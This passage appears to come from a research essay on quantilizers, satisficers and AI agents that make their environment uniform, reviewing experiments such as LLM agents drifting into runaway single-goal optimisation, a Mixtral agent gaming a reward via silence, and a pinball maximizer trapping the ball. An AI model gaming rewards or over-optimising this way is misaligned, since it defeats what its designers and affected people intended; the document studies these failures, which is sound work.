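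Training the imitation to match the human doesn't rule this out, because it mainly penalizes giving too little probability to things the human does. Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the human and trusts simpler ones more:

- Take any hypothesis that fits the human's past behaviour, and choose an event that has never happened before.
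- A second hypothesis agrees with the first until that event and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible utility.
- The past data fit both hypotheses equally well. If the event and the utility function are simple to describe, the second hypothesis is only slightly more complicated, so the imitator has to take it seriously.
- An agent can wait for the event and then follow the second hypothesis at a small total KL cost.

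The penalty doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator was trained on. More data make simple unprecedented events harder to find, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

This argument may apply especially well to homogenizing, because uniform plans are often simple to describe. "Plant maize in every field" is shorter than a plan that assigns a suitable crop to each field. An imitator that favours simple explanations might therefore give uniform plans more probability than people would in unfamiliar situations. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem concerns simple ways to earn a high reward, and some of those could produce a varied world.

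Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the original model played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive a separate classifier rated the student's replies. The agent could diverge from the original model by a total of either 10 or 20 nats over the conversation.

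With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, staying silent used very little of this budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, its behavior shifted in the same direction, but it could not reliably keep the student silent.

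GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of pairs, and more complex or unpredictable in 96%. Against the 10-nat agent, the figures were 85% and 71%. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total limit. Most of the divergence occurs when the agent switches to the simple behaviour, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token.

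The experiment involved a few training runs on one artificial task, and the simplicity of silence did not come from its being optimal, as it would in the theorem. But the experiment still shows a learned base giving an agent easy access to a behaviour that human teachers would very rarely choose. A quantilizer that ranked whole conversations by the same reward could also exploit that behaviour, up to its ceiling.

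Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, anything the human would never do has a probability of zero. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. It would also correct only errors of imitation. If people really do clear valleys, a pessimistic imitator that has learned this can still give clearing a substantial probability.

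### How uniform language models are

If language models supply the base distribution, the variety of their output limits the variety of plans a quantilizer can draw from. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) measured this variety using 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a motto. They sampled 50 responses per model to each request and scored the similarity of each pair with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Mixing several models may therefore add less variety to the base than one would expect.

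*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Among responses that answered the same request with different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* says that unrelated responses are only a reference for scale.

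Both teams asked models for a metaphor about time. In a new sample of 750 responses from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% compared time to a river. They agree that the responses are concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often people would do so given the same request. The models may be more uniform than people, which would be a flaw in the imitation, or they may be imitating people well, in which case a quantilizer based on them would inherit the uniformity from people.

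Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the origin of this uniformity. They trained a base model, which had learned only to predict text, on 950 ordinary instructions and 30 metaphors. The model then strongly preferred particular comparisons on four of the five topics tested, although the 30 metaphors were about other topics and contained none of those comparisons.

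They next added one example for each topic. When the example used the model's favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92% of responses, but when it used the sixth favourite, that one appeared in only 1 to 12%. The model did not pick up food comparisons, such as time to a sandwich, from a single example, and it needed five to seven repetitions to pick up the one for time. The training was not quantilizing, but the result matches the pattern in the inheritance argument, where selection strengthens what is already likely under the base distribution and has trouble introducing anything new.

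Prompts can widen the base distribution somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery, the responses spread over many more dimensions of the embedding space. The share of classifiable responses that expressed the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not change significantly. A quantilizer's designer therefore shouldn't assume that more varied wording means more varied plans.

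### When uniform output makes a uniform environment

The variety in a model's output can differ from the variety it produces in the environment. A model that tells every farmer to plant a mixture suited to the local soil produces uniform text and varied fields, while one that recommends maize in a thousand different wordings produces varied text and uniform fields.

Uniform output makes the environment more uniform when people act on it in place of something more varied. Suppose 30% of farmers would plant maize on their own, but a model recommends maize 80% of the time. The share planting maize rises to 35% if one farmer in ten follows the model, and to 80% if all of them do. By contrast, an additional river metaphor replaces another metaphor only if a writer uses it instead.

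Studies of writing provide some direct evidence of replacement. According to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), Padmakumar and He found that essays written with a feedback-tuned model varied less in content across authors, and they attributed this to less varied text from the model itself. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output diversity, adds that essays written with tuned models were less varied than those written with base models. Another study, which *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarizes, traced the effect to one model proposing similar ideas to different users, which may give each writer more ideas while reducing variety across the group.

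Changes in the environment can also affect the base distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses to use as a baseline, but discarded that plan because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A base distribution learned from such data to imitate people would partly imitate earlier models. If those models already favoured the most common ideas, each generation could start from a narrower base, even if designers never lowered q.

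### Ordinary actions and millions of copies

The case for a human base assumes that ordinary human actions do little harm on average, which Taylor left as an open question. Small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences, so most ordinary actions may turn out either very good or very bad. People can't tell which is which, and the benefits roughly cancel the harm. An agent that selects among these actions could keep most of the expected harm without the benefit, like the quantilizer that repeated only the gardener's destructive week. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper lists this among the cases where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

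Stocking a lake with fish is an ordinary action that can reduce variety. Most releases may do little, some may restore a lost population, and a few may introduce a species that displaces several others. If the displacing species also gives anglers the largest catch, a quantilizer that ranks releases by catch size will favour it. That release would not be unusual under the base distribution, so an action's rarity is a poor test of whether it threatens variety.

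Total harm also depends on the number of agents. If one person drains a pond on one day in 10,000, it might go unnoticed. A million exact imitations of that person would drain 100 ponds a day on average, and a million quantilizers with q = 0.01 could drain up to 10,000. The ceiling applies only to each agent's expected harm, and ponds that could recover from one loss a day might not recover from 10,000.

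Copies of a quantilizer may also make more similar choices than people do. A million quantilizers that each run a farm can plant maize everywhere, just as a single one can when it decides field by field. Even with q = 1, it matters whether they imitate one person or a population. A million imitations of a farmer who always plants maize would remove every other crop without any selection.

A designer could instead treat the behaviour of all the copies as one action and apply the ceiling to that. The base distribution would then have to describe how people decide for a million farms at once. Few individuals ever do this, and the best records of such decisions come from governments, large companies and the planners in Scott's book, who usually chose to make things uniform.

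## How built agents with bounded goals behave

A developer can give an AI system a bounded goal in two ways. One is to describe the goal to a system that already follows instructions, such as a language model, and rely on it to stop when it has enough. The other is to write the stopping rule into the program that chooses the system's actions. Researchers have tried both on a small scale and had problems with each, for different reasons.

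### Language models on tasks with limits

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, on simple tasks in which maximizing a single quantity is a mistake. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step it received the current quantities and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

| Task | Result |
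|---|---|
| Harvest potatoes steadily from a stock that regrows | GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude too much |
| Keep one quantity near a target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | One quantity often ended up far above its target |
| Divide ten units per step between two goals, each with diminishing rewards | All ten units often went to one goal |

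The failures usually followed a period of competent play. In one run with two quantities, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their target of 100 for about 40 steps. It then consumed too much of the second at almost every step and finished 227 units above the target. In another run the failure began at step 8, and by step 99 the model was consuming 325 units at a time. It finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

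On the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its ten units fairly evenly between the two goals. From step 11 it gave them all to the first goal, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the reward for one more unit is inversely proportional to the total so far, then at those totals a unit given to the second goal would have added seven times as much reward as a unit given to the first.

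Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models performed notably better when the prompt included a hint about the benefit of balancing the two goals. Even with this hint, GPT-4o mini gave everything to one goal from step 6 onwards in one run. Some runs went well to the end, but models that went wrong usually didn't recover.

Neither publication gives a failure rate, so it is hard to tell how common the drift was. In the runs that *BioBlue* prints, the drift starts between step 6 and step 67, but these numbers depend on what counts as drift. In the run where it starts at step 67, the second quantity was already 48 units above its target at step 62.

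Pihlakas and colleagues say they didn't combine the runs because failures began at different steps and affected different goals. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but the failures can still be counted. The count would be rough, since five failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. Pihlakas (2025) later proposed, in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a "Runaway Index" that would record how often models drift and when they start. As of July 2026, the list of posts by Three Laws, the research collective to which Pihlakas belongs, contained no such results.

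### Whether the models were maximizing

*BioBlue* compares these failures to the behaviour of a runaway optimizer and suggests four possible causes:

- The model copies the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the original instructions.
- The model falls back on the assumption that more is always better.
- Developers may have trained the model on a simple sum of rewards, for which concentrating on one goal is often good enough.
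- A long, repetitive task shifts the model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour.

The revised abstract of *BioBlue* favours the first explanation, although it leaves open why the drift occurs only with more than one goal.

The printed runs also seem to fit the first explanation best. In the task with two quantities, the model could consume any amount, so an agent trying to maximize consumption would have named an enormous number at once. GPT-4o mini instead consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it was still adding five at a time near the end. When it divided ten units between two goals, it gave the first goal 5, then 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both runs look more like continuing a number sequence than pursuing a goal. Pihlakas adds that the models ignored the negative rewards they received after drifting, which a reward maximizer would not do.

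One way to test whether copying causes the drift is to hide the model's past actions and show it only the current quantities, which are all it needs to act well. If copying is the cause, most of the drift should disappear. Pihlakas proposes this test but notes that a model might still infer from an extreme value that it should push the value further.

An instruction with a clear limit did not reliably limit what the models did, and for anyone who relies on the system, that result may matter more than its cause. But the experiment is weak evidence about satisficers. The models were prompted to "optimise for the best rewards", and part of the reward was for consumption itself. Nobody told them that a certain level was good enough, and nothing in how they chose actions enforced such a level. Both models are also much weaker than those of late 2026, which may drift less.

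The experiment also gave the models no way to homogenize their environment, because they could respond to random changes but couldn't remove the source. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) comes closer to that question. It studies whether language models keep making ecologically sound choices under pressure from a quota, a threat of decommissioning or an instruction to treat one metric as the only objective. The paper warns that under such pressure, a model that usually chooses well might irreversibly destroy living systems.

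The rest of a model's context and its training can outweigh an instruction, so some researchers want to change the training instead. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs using concave utility functions* proposes to train systems to recognize when they have enough of something and to prefer average results on all goals to extreme results on a few. If the training worked perfectly, such a system would be a bounded-utility maximizer, which could still gain from a simpler environment.

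### Learning rules that stop at good enough

Other researchers have built satisficing into the decision rule itself. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and has to learn their average rewards. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a standard rule for this setting. The agent picks at random while no action's average reward so far is above the aspiration level. Once at least one is, the agent picks the action with the highest average.

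An agent following this rule satisfices when it decides how long to search, but it maximizes among the actions it has already tried. Suppose the agent in the running example has an aspiration level of 0.7 and two options in each round. It can respond to all eight disturbances as well as possible, which succeeds 75% of the time, or it can first suppress disturbances 6 and 7 for that round, which always succeeds.

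The agent starts with no information, so half the time it tries suppression first, and it then never stops because suppression never fails. If it tries responding first, bad luck can pull its average below 0.7. It then goes back to choosing at random and may discover suppression. So the agent ends up suppressing the two disturbances in more than half of all runs, although responding was good enough from the start.

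*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) discusses a rule that gives more weight to familiar actions. The value of an action is:

(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level)

With an aspiration level of 0.7, responding has a surplus of 0.05 and suppression 0.3. The agent keeps responding as long as suppression makes up less than one-seventh of its past trials. For example, if it has suppressed the disturbances in 10 of 100 rounds, responding is worth 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and suppression is worth 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If it has suppressed them in 20 of 100 rounds, the values are 0.04 and 0.06, and the agent switches to suppression.

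Habit therefore protects the environment if the agent began by leaving it alone, but an agent that began with suppression will keep suppressing. Habit also gives no protection if the aspiration level is too high. At an aspiration level of 0.9, responding falls short by 0.15. An action that falls short has a negative value, which is closer to zero the less often the agent has tried the action. The agent therefore turns to unfamiliar options until it finds one that is good enough, which in this case is suppression.

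According to the same paper, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that, under specific conditions, the total expected loss from this rule stays finite however long the agent runs. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) extends the rule to agents that use neural networks, with tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart.

### Learning to hit a target

In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) tried to train agents that aim for a given total reward on average, rather than at least that much. This work was an early step towards the SatisfIA designs. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the total future reward that follows each action in each state. A normal Q-learner then takes the action with the highest estimate.

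The first method used a number λ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent chose actions so that its expected reward lay a fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. It minimized its reward at λ = 0 and maximized it at λ = 1. This worked predictably in bandit problems, where λ = 0.5 gave a result halfway between the extremes, but less predictably when actions affected which state came next. In one small example with a maximum of 20, the average reward was 20λ², so λ = 0.5 gave 5 rather than 10. A simulated boat race showed a similar curve.

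The designer could not choose λ to produce a particular result without first measuring how λ affected the result, so Dumas and Heitzig next gave the agent an explicit target. The simplest way to update a target is to subtract each reward as it arrives, but chance can make the remaining target impossible to reach. Suppose the target is 10 and the first action yields 15 half the time and 1 otherwise. After a reward of 1, the agent can aim for the remaining 9 and finish with 10. After a reward of 15, it would have to lose 5, which it cannot do, so its average total is 12.5 instead of 10.

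A second method, aspiration rescaling, fixes this in theory by adjusting the target to the range that is still achievable, but in practice it was less stable than simple subtraction. Early in training, the agent's estimates of future reward were too low, so almost any target looked out of reach, and the agent took the actions with the highest estimated reward regardless of its target. As it explored less, it got stuck with a policy that missed the target.

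Dumas and Heitzig explain why ordinary Q-learning doesn't have this problem. A maximizer only has to rank the best action first, so it still chooses correctly if it underestimates the value of every action by half. An agent that aims for a particular amount of reward needs accurate estimates. When they trained the upper and lower estimates separately, and for one million steps instead of 100,000, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the boat race and in a repeated bandit problem. Rescaling still did poorly in an empty grid that the agent had to cross.

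This failure matters for homogenizing because a threshold satisficer also acts on an estimate of what it can achieve. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.7 can succeed 75% of the time with all eight disturbances in place, but estimates that it can succeed only 50% of the time. Every plan it rates as acceptable then involves removing disturbances, so it removes them unnecessarily, even if the designer set a safe threshold. A learning agent is most likely to make this mistake early, when its estimates are worst, and improving them later won't reverse a permanent removal.

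Later designs, such as the algorithm in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, avoid the problem by assuming the agent has a correct model of the world. Dima and colleagues suggest that their extension to several goals could be adapted to learning, which would probably bring back the need for accurate estimates.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilizers on three modified games in which the agent's score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. For each game, Carey also trained an agent to maximize the score.

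| Game | What the designer wanted | Score given to the agent | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley quickly | Distance to the right at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Keep a simulated robot hopping forwards | Average forward lean | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score well without trapping the ball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

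The trapped ball is a small example of homogenizing. A ball in play can go almost anywhere, and the player has to respond to each new position. Once the ball is trapped, it stays in one corner, and the player can keep it there by repeating the same nudge. The agent wasn't scored on predictability, but making the game more uniform helped it earn more points.

To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked recordings of human play by score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. There were 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. The results cover pure imitation (q = 1) and quantilizers with q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although another part of the paper gives the quantilizers' range as 0.125 to 0.5.

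The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games, judged by what the designer wanted. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than pure imitation, and only in Hopper. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's statement that quantilizing outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

In Hopper, unlike the other two games, people who leaned further forwards also tended to hop better, which probably explains the result. Selecting for lean therefore also selected for better play. The maximizer leaned far further than any person had, and the relationship no longer held there. The quantilizer stayed within the range of human play and kept the benefit.

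Video Pinball is the only one of the three games that meets the conditions for Carey's theoretical guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward can only be a penalty, but quantilizing still didn't help there. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while Carey's agents had to learn from a limited number of recordings. With q = 0.01, the top fraction would contain 38 Hopper runs but only about four games of pinball, which is very little to learn from. Lowering q may therefore reduce skill as well as safety, unless there are a great many human examples.

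The experiment supports the claim that quantilizers avoid some extreme strategies that maximizers find, but it gives less support to the claim that they are more useful than plain imitation. It doesn't settle how well quantilizers protect variety. In pinball, that would depend on how often people trap the ball and how well they score when they do.

### Agents rewarded for a predictable world

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that reduce variety on purpose. Their agent keeps a running model of the states it has seen in the current episode, and its reward for reaching a state s is the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to s:

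reward = log p(s)

Familiar states have a high probability and give the agent more reward. Over time, the agent does best by minimizing the entropy of the states it visits.

This simple reward produced surprisingly capable behavior. In *Tetris*, where blocks pile up unless the player clears them, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward for clearing rows or surviving. In two scenarios based on the shooting game *Doom*, it learned to avoid fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects struck them.

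Berseth and colleagues also estimated how much entropy each agent produced compared with one that acted at random. Negative numbers mean less variety than random play:

| Game | Surprise-minimizing agent | Novelty-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Doom*, "DefendTheLine" | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| *Tetris* | −11.9 | 1.5 |
| *Doom*, "TakeCover" | −7.3 | −1.2 |
| *River Raid* | 5.8 | −5.5 |

The method worked well in the first three games, where a passive player soon faces new and disruptive events. It failed in *River Raid*, where the agent ended up with higher entropy than under random play.

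These agents lowered entropy in ways that would affect other inhabitants very differently. Clearing rows in *Tetris* keeps the board itself simple, while bracing at a cliff edge just keeps the agent stable. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the best policy was to find a safe room that the enemies couldn't enter, which left the rest of the maze as it was. Searching for the room made the agent's experience less predictable at first, and the agent found it only after Berseth and colleagues added a reward for exploring. Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. The reward for lowering entropy doesn't distinguish between building a shelter and stopping the weather, so the agent will do whichever is easier to carry out or discover.

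How many disturbances the agent removes also depends on what it can observe. Suppose it sees only which of the eight disturbances in the running example has occurred, and can remove them freely. Its average reward approaches −3 bits per step with all eight in place, about −2.6 bits with six, and zero with one. It would therefore remove seven, including some it could have handled. An agent that maximizes success gains nothing by removing more than two.

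Predictability is the goal of these agents, so their behaviour isn't evidence that agents with other goals will seek it. In a more relevant experiment, Berseth and colleagues added the predictability reward to an ordinary task reward. Agents then learned faster to walk and to survive in "DefendTheLine", and they fell or died less often. In tasks where the main danger is disruption, seeking familiar states helped with the original goal. A developer who wants faster training might therefore add such a reward without wanting a more uniform world.

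All of these agents maximized their reward, and the paper includes no satisficing or quantilizing version. A threshold satisficer with the same reward could leave all eight disturbances in place if its threshold were −3 bits, but it would have to remove at least two if its threshold were −2.6 bits.

### Comparing decision rules in the same environment

Carey changed the decision rule but didn't measure variety directly. Berseth and colleagues did measure entropy, though only for agents that maximize. A direct test would change only the decision rule, with the same environment and utility function, and count the disturbances that remain.

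The running example would be enough for a first version. Each agent chooses one of the same 320 plans as before, 64 of which permanently remove disturbances 6 and 7. The definitions predict the following results, with a uniform base distribution for the quantilizers:

| Decision rule | How often the agent removes 6 and 7 | Average variety left |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | 20% | 2.92 bits |
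| Quantilizer with q = 0.25 | 37% | 2.85 bits |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 that picks at random | 64% | 2.74 bits |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 69% | 2.71 bits |
| Maximizer | 100% | 2.58 bits |

About 20 runs of each agent would usually be enough to distinguish the satisficer from random choice. Comparing these predictions with the behavior of agents that have to learn their success rates would be more interesting. If the problem with aspiration rescaling is general, a learning satisficer should remove the disturbances more than 64% of the time, because it underestimates how well it can do without removing them.

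Two variations would help explain the results. In the first, the agent can remove disturbances 0 and 1 instead of 6 and 7. Removing them makes the world equally simple but lowers the agent's success rate, so an agent that still removes them often is probably doing so because of its base distribution or search order. In the second, the agent has a third response and removal carries a small penalty. A maximizer would then leave all eight disturbances in place, so an agent that continued to remove them would be doing so for some reason other than success.

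The same environment could be used to compare an agent told to satisfice with one whose decision rule satisfices. In the first condition, a language model would be told that a 70% success rate is enough and would choose a plan itself. In the second, the model would only propose plans and estimate how often each succeeds, and a separate program would pick at random among those with estimates of at least 70%. If only the first agent drifted towards removing everything, the problem would be how the model follows instructions. If both did, the model's proposals or estimates would be the more likely cause.

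Recommender systems would be a more realistic setting, with clicks as the utility and users' changing tastes as the disturbances. The experimenter would have to measure variety both within each user's reading and across all users, because users can become more predictable without becoming more alike. Suppose every user initially splits their reading equally between politics and sport, which is one bit of variety per user. If half the users later read only politics and the other half only sport, each user's variety has fallen to zero, but the variety across all users is still one bit. A system with accurate information about each user gains when individual users become more predictable and may not need them to become alike, whereas a system that shows everyone the same posts gains only if they do become alike.
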